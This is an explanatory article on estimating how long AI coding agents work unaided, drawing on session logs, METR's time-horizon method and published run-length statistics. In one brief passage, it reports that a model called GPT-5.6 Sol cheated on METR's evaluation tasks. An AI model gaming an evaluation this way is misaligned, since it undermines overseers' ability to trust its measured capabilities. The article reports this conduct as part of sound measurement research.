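# Estimating how long AI coding agents can work alone from session length and human interventions

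## What the logs record and what a time horizon means

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A person types a request, the agent works on it for seconds or hours, and the person steps in when the agent asks a question, goes wrong or finishes.

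The time horizon, introduced in 2025 by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is the best-known measure of how much a coding agent can do alone. It is the length of task that the agent completes without help 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the same task. METR estimates it from a fixed set of test tasks. Coding agents also leave detailed records of everyday use, so it might be possible to estimate a time horizon from real work instead.

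The main reason to estimate time horizons from session logs is the cost of measuring them with timed tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first such measurement, drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to cover 170 tasks. Long tasks cost the most because somebody has to be paid for every hour, and agents keep outgrowing the existing tasks. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original figures mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The report also mentions automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts among the organisation's other work.

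Claude Code and Codex both save a log of each session by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected these logs from 43 developers over about eight months, covering 4,265 sessions and more than 430,000 agent actions. The two products use different formats, but both store the user's messages, the agent's visible replies, the model's reasoning in encrypted form, each action with its result, the model's name and the permission setting. Every event has a timestamp. Neither format has a field for how long a person would have needed to do the work or whether the work was good.

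Somebody has to add those two things. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents inside the company completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The task lengths are also estimates.

### Sessions, runs, steps and tool calls

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code and asks it to repair a failing test for a function that reads dates. The model first runs the test and opens the file that contains it. After reading the error message, it opens the date function, changes one line, and runs the test again. It then replies that the test passes.

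Each of the five actions there is a *tool call*. A *step* is one call to the language model together with the tool calls it produces. This request also took five steps, since the first step produced two tool calls and the last produced only the reply. A *run* is everything from the developer's message until the agent stops. Zhu and colleagues call this a "request", and other sources call it a "turn". If the developer now asks for a second test covering leap years, a second run begins in the same *session*, the continuing conversation in which earlier messages, files and results remain available to the model.

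A session can therefore contain many runs, so it is not a unit of work. At least half the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had a single run, while one in a hundred had 137 or more. Runs vary almost as much in length, with a median of two tool calls and a mean of 10.8.

### Three clocks

The example above involves three different lengths of time. Suppose the run took three minutes, the developer went to lunch for an hour before asking for the second test, and a person without AI would have needed 20 minutes for the repair.

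*Elapsed session time* runs from the opening of the session to its close, including any breaks the user takes. *Agent run time* counts only the periods between a user's message and the point where the agent stops, though these can include idle minutes when the agent is waiting for permission to do something. Both can be computed from timestamps. *Human task time*, the 20 minutes, is how long a person would have taken to do the same work. Since no person did it, the estimate has to come from outside the log.

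An agent's run time and human task time also depend on different things. If Anthropic doubled the speed of its servers, the agent's run would get shorter, but the repair would still take a person 20 minutes. Human task time depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR's published figures are for someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who has the skills but does not know the project.

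### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first needs tasks of known length. Kwa and colleagues used tasks that take from three seconds (picking the shell script out of four file names) to a working day or more (one eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run about 30 times faster). Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR then times skilled professionals on the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that human timings were missing or unusable for 29% of the 228 tasks, and that an expert's value is used instead.

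Agents get the same tasks, six independent runs at each. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. What remains is a list of successes and failures against human task times, and METR fits a logistic curve to it:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right)=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the human task time, $p(t)$ is the agent's probability of success on tasks of that length, $\alpha$ expresses how capable the agent is, and $\beta$ how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon $h$ is

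$$h=2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

If $t$ is in minutes, an invented agent with $\beta=0.6$ and $\alpha=4.144$ has $\alpha/\beta=6.907$ and $h=120$ minutes. Each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6, so it has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for two hours and 35% for four. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, with 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones.

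A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The straight line in $\log_2 t$ is a simplification. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 human minutes, then rises steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon relative to a distribution of tasks. A note that METR published nine months after the original paper reports horizons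 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. A horizon computed from an agent's usage logs would therefore apply to the mix of tasks its users gave it.

According to METR, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is. Readers often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent whose runs last a few minutes can have a horizon of many hours. METR does not publish agents' running times because they vary so much with the company serving the model and the software around it.

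METR's tests also differ from ordinary use in two ways. METR counts a task as long only if the work is coherent, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. None of the tasks behind its 2025 figures involved back-and-forth with a human, while usage logs mostly record such exchanges.

### The latest figures

Time horizons have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it passes to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos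 Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success, where the tests still have plenty of tasks.

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites coverage in The Information, the update puts the time horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the added tasks are estimated to take far longer than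 the earlier ones, and that some are more open-ended. One open-ended task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The work-week figure therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and agents do worse where success is a matter of judgment.

METR's page, whose list of updates runs to May 2026, names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR does not give a separate reason for each, but says that its capacity is limited, that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that it publishes only estimates it can stand behind. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model cheated on tasks. Metavert gives its time horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR excludes them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR endorsed none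 of these estimates.

Even METR's own time horizons are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human timings included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variant. An estimate from logs that is half or twice METR's would therefore not conflict with it.

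### One log, five answers

The following log is invented. A developer wants to move a small web application to a new login system, a job that would take a skilled person 4 hours without AI. The session stays open for 6 hours and contains four runs.

| Run | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | The agent asked the developer a question |
| 2 | 20 minutes | The developer interrupted the agent |
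| 3 | 15 minutes | The agent delivered a result, which the developer corrected |
| 4 | 5 minutes | The agent delivered a result, which the developer accepted |

The runs add up to 80 minutes. How long did the agent work autonomously?

If the time horizon is the mean run length, it is 20 minutes. The mean is the easiest figure to compute and compare, but it falls when a developer adds a few quick requests at the end of a job. Without run 4, which was one such request, the mean would be 25 minutes. If the time horizon is the longest run, it is 40 minutes. That figure can only go up as more logs are included, so a heavy user will seem to have a more autonomous agent than a light user of the same product.

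The 80 minutes of run time are a fair measure of how much the agent worked, but not of how long it worked *alone*, because the developer redirected it three times. The 4 hours are human task time, the right unit for a time horizon, but they cover a whole job that the agent finished only with the developer's help. The 6 hours mostly reflect the developer's day, since no run was in progress for 280 of those 360 minutes.

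The largest answer is 18 times the smallest, and each could be reported as "autonomy length". None is a time horizon, because measuring one requires many tasks of different lengths, each attempted without help and scored. In a METR test, nobody would have answered the agent's question at minute 40. The agent would have had to guess, and its guess might have been good enough. By the curve above, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes a four-hour job unaided about 35% of the time. Because the developer answered, we can't tell from the log whether the agent would have completed this one alone.

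## Counting runs and interventions in session logs

In the last example, we assumed that the start and end of each run were known. Session logs don't mark these points, so analysts must decide which events start a run, which end it, and which count as human interventions. Researchers have made different choices, which is one reason their published run lengths differ.

### Where a run starts and ends

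The most detailed published procedure is the one for TraceLab. SyFI, the research group behind the dataset, goes through each agent's steps in file order and does the following:

1. At each step, find the model's earliest output (reasoning, text or a tool call) and look for user messages that came before it. If there are several, take the latest.
2. If there is such a message, close any run still open in that session and open a new one at the message's timestamp.
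3. Move the end of the open run to the time of the step's last output.
4. At the end of the file, close whatever is still open, so that the last run of every session counts too.

Taking the latest message matters in resumed sessions, where old messages can reappear in front of the new one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times a run from when Claude starts working to when it stops, whether because it has finished, it has asked a question or the user has interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counts a run from the user's prompt to the agent's written response.

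These rules give different results when Claude Code asks something through its question tool. Anthropic counts the question as the end of the run, but Baumann and colleagues don't, because the agent hasn't given its response yet. Zhu and colleagues time the question as a tool call, which can take minutes while the agent waits for the user's answer. The agent isn't working during that wait, so to estimate how long it works alone, it is better to end the run at the question and start the next one at the answer.

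### How a run ended

Every run needs a label for how it ended, because a run that finishes a repair and an equally long run that crashes are different evidence of how long an agent can work alone. Most labels can come from events in the log or in Claude Code's telemetry, a separate stream of usage events that an organisation can export.

| Ending | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Finished | A written reply that asks nothing, with no tool calls outstanding |
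| Question | A call to the question tool, or a reply that asks the user something |
| Interruption | A marker in the log that the user stopped the request |
| Crash | Repeated failed requests to the model, or a log that breaks off after a tool call |

"Finished" only means that the agent stopped on its own, and the work may still be wrong or missing. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the reference for this telemetry, states that a model's refusal arrives as a normal response and triggers no error event. Claude Code logs refusals as a separate event, and an analyst who doesn't check for that event will count refusals as finished runs.

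Questions are harder to find, because an agent can ask one in an ordinary reply as well as through the question tool. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in about 3% of runs, and were surprised that this was so far below Anthropic's figure. Anthropic had Claude read a sample of stops and give the reason for each. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the SWE-chat figure covers only calls to the question tool, it leaves out questions in ordinary replies, which might explain part of the gap.

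Interruptions are easy to identify in session logs, but they do not always mean the agent failed. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before it changes any code. The tool call that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. These users were rejecting or amending a plan, so the endings could equally be labelled as questions. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users added missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on.

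### Miscounted interventions

Users can type while the agent is still working. In TraceLab's logs, these messages reach the model with the next tool result. Zhu and colleagues classify each step by its first input, which here is the tool result, so they count the step as tool-initiated and miss the user's intervention. A message that never leads to another model call isn't counted as a step. Under SyFI's timing procedure, however, a message delivered with a tool result would end one run and start another, because it comes before the step's first output. This may be why the average session has 9.2 requests but only 8.9 user-initiated steps. The gap is only about 3%, but it affects runs that a person was steering, which are the most important to count correctly when estimating autonomy.

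The opposite mistake is to count a machine's message as a person's. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. Some people have Claude Code open further agent sessions, where a model writes the "user" messages, and METR warns that these can look the same as typed ones. It checked 100 supposedly human messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious errors. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the check would miss model-written messages that looked typed. The check is good enough for seven people at METR in January 2026, but not for users whose agents prompt one another all day.

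Similarly, Claude Code's telemetry records a prompt-submission event even on turns that Claude Code starts by itself, so counting these events can overstate the number of human messages. Each event has an identifier that links it to the latest prompt, which makes it easy to group events into runs but doesn't show who started them.

Approvals are easier to attribute. For each permission decision, the telemetry gives a source:

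- "config" means that a setting or an earlier permission decided, without asking anyone.
- "hook" means that a script decided.
- Four other values mean that the user approved, refused or dismissed the request.

Only the last group should count as interventions, and even these entries can overstate how often the user stepped in. If a user chooses "don't ask again" in an interactive session, Claude Code logs one user decision and then "config" for later matches. In non-interactive sessions, it logs every later match as another user decision, so an unattended overnight job could show dozens of approvals that the user didn't give during the run. Versions before 2.1.216 also logged some failed permission requests as refusals by the user. OpenAI's Codex makes a similar distinction between sources. Its telemetry records each decision as approved, denied or aborted, and the source as either the configuration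 or the user, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026).

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, warn that the traces agents leave in software repositories are incomplete, differ between products and change quickly. Telemetry has the same problems. A software update can change the number of interventions even when users behave as before, so it helps to record the version number with every run.

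The largest disagreement is over what counts as an intervention. In SWE-chat, users interrupt Claude Code in 4.5% of runs. In about 46% of prompts, they push back after the agent has stopped, by correcting it, rejecting the work or reporting that it fails. Counting pushback as intervention therefore raises the rate from about one run in 22 to about one in two. The higher figure is less certain because a language model classified the prompts. On whether a prompt was pushback, the model matched the human labels for 79 of 100 prompts, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 94%. Leaving corrections out would still be worse, because a correction is often the only sign in the log that a "finished" run had failed.

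### A worked count

The following log is invented. A developer wants users of a website to be able to download their data.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer asks for an export button |
| 10:06 | The developer approves a command |
| 10:10 | While the agent works, the developer writes that the file should use semicolons |
| 10:18 | The agent asks, through its question tool, which date format to use |
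| 10:20 | The developer answers |
| 10:30 | The agent reports that the export works |
| 10:35 | The developer writes that the header row is missing |
| 10:38 | The developer interrupts the agent |

There are five interventions: the approval, the message about semicolons, the answer, the correction and the interruption. Someone who counts only interruptions would find one. The run lengths also depend on the rule:

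| Rule | Lengths in minutes | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Only a reply or an interruption ends a run | 30, 3 | 30 |
| The same, but a message sent during a run starts a new one | 10, 20, 3 | 20 |
| A question also ends a run, but a message sent during it doesn't | 18, 10, 3 | 18 |
| Intervention gaps: the run time from one intervention to the next | 6, 4, 8, 10, 3 | 10 |

The longest stretch of "autonomous" work in the same log is either 30 or 10 minutes, depending on the counting rule. The first two rules also give a total of 33 minutes instead of 31, because they include the two minutes the agent spent waiting for an answer.

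Intervention gaps come closest to measuring how long the agent worked without any human input, but they may be too strict. A developer who approves a harmless command tells the agent nothing about the task, and if that approval is not counted, the gaps are 10, 8, 10 and 3 minutes. It is best to store the time and kind of every intervention, which makes it possible to recompute the gaps later with or without approvals.

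### Which runs to include

Runs are a better unit than sessions because session size varies between datasets. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, reports about four runs in a typical session. TraceLab's average is 9.2, and SWE-chat has about 13 prompts per session. Session boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary, because clearing the conversation in Claude Code creates a new session identifier, while resuming a session keeps its existing one.

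The number of interventions per session also depends on how many runs the session contains. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session between August and December 2025. They may have intervened less during each run, or their sessions may have contained fewer runs. Counting interventions per run, or per hour of run time, would help distinguish these explanations.

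It also matters whether a person was present during the run. Anthropic's run lengths and the sessions in its later study come only from interactive use of Claude Code. Anthropic describes the non-interactive use left out of the later study as "a substantial share of activity". Baumann and colleagues remove data that seems to come from bots. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on Claude Code telemetry from companies, doesn't separate the two kinds of use. Jellyfish's researchers looked at a few of the longest runs and found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that ran a scheduled check every 10 minutes without producing anything. A scheduled agent that does real work is good evidence of autonomy, since nobody is there to help, but one that only checks for changes would add hours of run time and no work. Scheduled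 runs therefore need a separate count, and somebody has to look at what they did.

Agents can also hand parts of a job to subagents, which happens in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. If the main agent starts three subagents and waits while they work in parallel for 10 minutes, that counts as one run of 10 minutes. Counting each agent's work separately would give four runs, three of which began with instructions that no person wrote. Claude Code's telemetry labels each model request as coming from the main agent, a subagent or an auxiliary process, so analysts can combine the work into one run.

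Some people run several main agents at once. The heaviest user in METR's study averaged 2.32 main agents at a time, and the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. A long stretch without interventions may therefore only mean that the user was busy with another agent. METR advises against treating transcripts from the same person as independent observations.

### Published run lengths

Four sources give run lengths for coding agents in everyday use.

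| Source | Runs covered | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code use, autumn 2025 to February 2026 | About 45 s | – | – | From under 25 to over 45 min, then a decline |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code runs in SWE-chat, January to September 2026 | About 20 s | Under 1.5 min | – | 55 min |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | – |
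| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code use at companies, spring 2026 | 1 min | 8 min (95th percentile) | 27 min | 94 min |

In all four sources, most runs end within about a minute, but the share of long runs differs. TraceLab's 99th percentile is about 45 minutes, roughly the same as Anthropic's 99.9th percentile at its peak, so runs at least that long were roughly ten times as common among TraceLab's developers as among Claude Code users in general.

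Much of this depends on who is in each sample. TraceLab records the daily work of its own research community, people who build and test computer systems, and tools such as test programs take up about 60% of their run time. The sample is also small. Its 2,783 hours of run time, at an average of 4.3 minutes per run, make about 39,000 runs, so the top 0.1% would be 39 runs, which could all belong to two or three people. The public release leaves out the text of messages and tool results, so outsiders can check the timings but can't label questions and corrections from the text.

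SWE-chat has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 developers who work in public repositories and installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves agent sessions alongside the code. Many of their requests are small, with 18% of prompts asking the agent to explain existing code and 13% asking for routine version-control operations. About 16% of sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. If a user discards all of the agent's work, the session never reaches the repository, so some of the worst runs are missing. Between the April and September 2026 releases, the dataset more than tripled in size, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%. Some of the rise in kept code may reflect which users joined.

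Anthropic's data has the widest coverage, but its researchers can't read the sessions for privacy reasons. Claude classifies the sessions, and outsiders can't access the data.

Counting rules add to the differences in reported run lengths. SWE-chat and TraceLab include time spent waiting for answers to questions, which Anthropic's definition leaves out. Jellyfish Research counts in whole minutes and adds one, so its shortest possible run is one minute, and the true median behind its reported median of one minute could be 20 or 45 seconds. It also includes idle gaps within a run. Jellyfish Research calls these figures session lengths, although it defines the measure for turns, its word for runs. Anthropic's summary likewise uses the phrase "longest-running sessions" for a measurement of single runs.

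Means are even harder to compare than percentiles. In SWE-chat, the mean run lasts 6.3 minutes for prompts about writing code and 3.5 minutes for prompts about understanding or testing it. Both means are well above the 90th percentile for Claude Code in the same dataset. Either a few very long runs account for most of the mean, or the other agents in the dataset behave very differently.

### The dispute over the longest runs

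Anthropic bases its main claim about autonomy on the 99.9th percentile of run length, which only one run in a thousand exceeds. This percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds and almost every percentile below the 99th hardly moved. Anthropic argues that this pattern is to be expected in a fast-growing product, because new users have less experience and are less likely to give the agent full latitude. The longest runs come from the most ambitious uses, so they show where autonomy is heading. Anthropic also points out that the rise was smooth across model releases, when it should have jumped at each release if better models were the only cause. It concludes that the models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

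A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, called it "disingenuous" to measure autonomy by the most extreme usage. On this view, the figure may show only how extreme users behave, and singling it out when lower percentiles have no clear trend looks like data mining.

The 99.9th percentile of run length can fall sharply when the mix of users changes, even if existing users work as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude Code handles a million runs a week, 20,000 of them from heavy users. If 5% of the heavy users' runs last longer than 45 minutes and nobody else's do, those 1,000 runs are the top 0.1%, and the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users then add a million short runs, the top 0.1% becomes 2,000 runs, which equals 10% of the heavy users' runs. If 10% of the heavy users' runs last longer than 25 minutes, the 99.9th percentile falls to 25 minutes.

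Something like this may have happened when the figure declined after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space adds that the figure recovered when Opus 4.6 came out.

The same arithmetic partly supports Anthropic's account of the earlier rise. New users lower the 99.9th percentile, yet it doubled while many were joining. Either heavy users' runs got longer, or heavy users grew in number faster than other users. Only the first would mean that agents were working alone for longer, and finding out which happened would require following a fixed group of users.

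The argument from smoothness is weaker because people take time to switch to a new model and to trust it with longer jobs, so a real improvement could look gradual. Jellyfish Research split its figures by model and found that the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 started low, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90. Opus 4.6 had stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. Jellyfish Research reads this as a sign that new models run for longer, but the two models differed little after the spike.

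In later data from SWE-chat, covering January to September 2026, the median run length was stable and the 99.9th percentile went up and down rather than continuing to climb. METR estimates that time horizons grew severalfold in less than a year, so even the longest runs are a poor guide to what agents can do.

We can therefore learn little about the typical user from the 99.9th percentile, as the critics argue, or about long tasks from the median, as Anthropic argues. Long runs are worth keeping when estimating a time horizon because they are the most likely to contain work that would take a person hours. Analysts should keep each one as a separate case, recording the user, how the run ended and every intervention, and should limit how many runs any one user can contribute.

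## Separating the agent's work from waiting

A 40-minute run may include half an hour of waiting for someone to approve a command. Run lengths therefore overstate how long the agent was working. A better measure is *active agent time*, which counts only time when the model is generating or a tool is executing. To calculate it, an analyst removes the gaps between runs, then removes the time within runs spent waiting for people, and then decides how to treat long-running tools.

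### Gaps between runs

Most of the time that a session is open falls between runs. Zhu and colleagues divided the time in TraceLab as follows:

| Time measured | Waiting for the user | Generation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed session time | 92.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Elapsed session time, with each idle gap capped at one hour | 64.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| Run time | – | 41.0% | 59.8% |

Some rows add up to slightly more than 100% because the model can generate while a tool is running, and tools can run in parallel.

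The first two rows describe the same agent work, an average of 16.1 minutes of generation and 23.5 minutes of tool execution per session, and differ only in how they treat long breaks. The average session was open for 8.2 hours, or 1.8 hours if each break is capped at one hour. SyFI based the cap on how long model providers keep a conversation cached, not on how long people spend thinking. The cap doesn't affect active agent time, which excludes breaks entirely.

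These shares changed little as the dataset grew. By 24 July 2026, the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, listed 8,058 sessions from 52 people. According to the site, waiting for the user made up 91.6% of elapsed time in this larger set, while tools made up 61.0% of run time and generation 37.7%.

A small share of long waits accounts for most of the idle time. According to SyFI TraceLab, the median wait for a user's message is about 86 seconds and roughly 95% of waits end within an hour, but waits longer than an hour make up about 90% of the idle time. The longest was about 31 days. Sessions with a single run have no gaps, so an analyst who forgot to remove the gaps would still measure many sessions about correctly but would greatly overestimate the agent's total working time.

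*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 35,037 sessions of a commercial coding agent on a single day. The median session was active for 20% of its lifetime. This isn't directly comparable with TraceLab's much lower 8%, which is a share of all the hours in its dataset and is therefore dominated by sessions left open for days. The median gives every session equal weight, and the study covered only 24 hours. It also counted waits for approvals and subagents as idle time, though some of those waits fall inside runs.

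SyFI measures a wait from the last event of any kind to the user's next message, which can count working time as waiting when the user types during a run. Suppose the agent starts a ten-minute test and the user sends a message six minutes in. If the log records when the user typed it, those six minutes count as waiting for the user, even though the test was running. It is safer to remove only the time when no run is in progress.

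### Waits for people inside runs

TraceLab times questions to the user as tool calls, so part of its tool time is spent waiting for the user. In the enlarged dataset, Claude Code's question tool accounts for about 664 hours, second only to Claude Code's shell commands at about 1,247 hours, according to SyFI TraceLab. The tool that presents a plan for the user's approval adds 239 hours over 672 calls, an average of 21 minutes each.

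Together, these two tools make up about 39% of the roughly 2,293 hours of tool time that SyFI TraceLab reports for Claude Code. The dataset has about 84,500 runs averaging 3.7 minutes, or some 5,200 hours in total, so agents spent around a sixth of all run time waiting for an answer or a decision on a plan. TraceLab's figure of about 60% for tools therefore overstates how long tools were working. These two tools have distinctive names in the log, so an analyst can find the waits and remove them.

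Permission waits are harder to remove because they happen inside ordinary tool calls. If the agent tries to install a package and the user takes five minutes to approve it, the installation appears to take more than five minutes in a log that records only the times of the call and its result.

Codex also reports how long the command itself ran. Zhu and colleagues compared the two times for 253,391 Codex tool calls and found that 77.8 of 418.1 hours (18.6%) fell outside the reported execution time. Most of this excess came from shell commands, which they hypothesize need approval more often. However, the excess also includes time spent starting the shell, scheduling the command and returning its output. The share is 21.7% in the enlarged dataset, which SyFI TraceLab treats as an upper bound on approvals and other waiting around the call.

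The distribution of these delays somewhat supports the hypothesis. For 90% of the calls, the delay was at most 0.24 seconds, too short for a person to read and approve a command. Those calls add up to at most about 15 hours, so the slowest tenth of calls account for at least 62 of the 77.8 hours. Approvals could explain many of these longer delays, but an overloaded computer could too.

Subtracting the 18.6% from TraceLab's tool share would remove that time twice, because TraceLab already uses the command's own execution time wherever Codex reports one. For Claude Code, TraceLab calculates tool times from the timestamps of calls and results, so they include time spent waiting for approval. It gives no comparable estimate of the excess because Claude Code's logs rarely record execution time separately.

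An organisation can measure Claude Code's permission waits directly if it turns on Anthropic's tracing feature before the sessions it wants to study. The feature, which is in beta and off by default, times the wait for a permission decision separately from the time the tool takes to run. Some of these waits are for an automatic check, so the analyst also needs the source of each decision to know whether a person was involved.

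A company that only runs the model has less information. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing*, a guide to logging agents' requests on a model server, estimates tool time as the gap between the end of one model response and the arrival of the next request. This method can't separate tool execution from other delays, so it would again count a slow approval as tool time.

### Slow tools and hung processes

In TraceLab, calls longer than one minute make up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time. Since tools take about 60% of run time, these slow calls take roughly half of run time. In some of them, the agent is waiting for an answer to a question, but many run programs that take a long time to finish.

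*Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found that Python made up 3.7% of the programs Claude Code ran from the shell but more than half of their total running time. For Codex, it was 10.0% of programs and 35.7% of running time. The timings cover only shell calls that ran a single program, which excludes 84% of Claude Code's calls. We also can't tell from the language alone whether a Python program was a test, a data analysis or a training job.

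Builds and training jobs belong in active agent time, because they move the task forward and nobody is helping the agent while they run. But they add hours without adding many decisions. The average step in TraceLab takes 11.5 seconds of generation and 16.8 seconds of tool execution, so a three-hour run at that pace would have about 380 steps. An agent that starts a three-hour training job and then reports the result might take only three steps. If both runs count as three hours of autonomy, the second agent gets the same credit despite having hundreds fewer chances to make a mistake. It is therefore worth recording the number of steps and keeping separate totals for generation, short tool calls and long tool calls.

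Steps and calls are not quite equivalent across products. When a command takes more than about a second, Codex leaves it running in the background and checks on it with further tool calls, so a ten-minute test may be one long call in Claude Code and many short ones in Codex. This probably helps explain why calls over a minute make up 92% of Claude Code's tool time but 61% of Codex's. To compare the two fairly, an analyst has to follow each Codex command through to the last check, as Zhu and colleagues do in their analysis of shell commands.

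A hung process has stopped making progress but hasn't exited. In a log with only start and end times, it looks just like a long build, and a run that contains a hung process looks like a long stretch of autonomous work.

Timing rules also treat hangs inconsistently. Under the rule in SyFI Trace Atlas, the project's online documentation, a run ends at the model's last output. If a command hangs for 20 minutes and the user then interrupts, those 20 minutes aren't counted, because the model produced nothing after starting the command. If the command times out and the agent carries on, all 20 minutes count. Anthropic's measure runs until Claude stops, so it includes the hang in both cases. SyFI's rule handles a hang that ends in an interruption better, but it also leaves out real work when a user interrupts a test that was running normally.

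One sign of a hang is a command that takes many times longer than it usually does in the same project, produces no output, and ends in a timeout or an interruption. Analysts should mark these runs but keep them in the dataset. A person doing the job would probably notice after a while that the command was stuck, so an agent that waits for hours has failed at an important part of working alone.

The model's own time also includes *compaction*. When a conversation nears the maximum length the model can handle, the agent has the model replace it with a summary. Chang and colleagues recorded 3,170 compactions, averaging 156 seconds each. In TraceLab, only 9.7% of sessions had any, but those sessions averaged 3.7. It is reasonable to count compaction as active time because the agent couldn't continue a long job without it, even though it doesn't advance the task directly.

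### The login example

The invented job of moving a web application to a new login system can now be split up further. Removing the gaps between runs left 80 of the session's 360 minutes. Suppose that during the first run the agent asked for permission to install a package while the developer was on the phone, and waited 10 minutes for an answer. The 80 minutes might then divide like this:

| Run | Length | Waiting for permission | Generation | Tools |
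|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 80 | 10 | 32 | 38 |

Active agent time is 70 minutes, with 32 minutes of generation and 38 of tool execution. Excluding waiting reduces the longest run from 40 minutes to 30 and the mean run from 20 to 17.5.

The developer interrupted run 2. If a hung test took up 11 of the run's 12 tool minutes, at most 59 of the 70 active minutes in the log were useful. Under SyFI's rule, run 2 would be only 9 minutes long, because the model's last output was the command that started the test.

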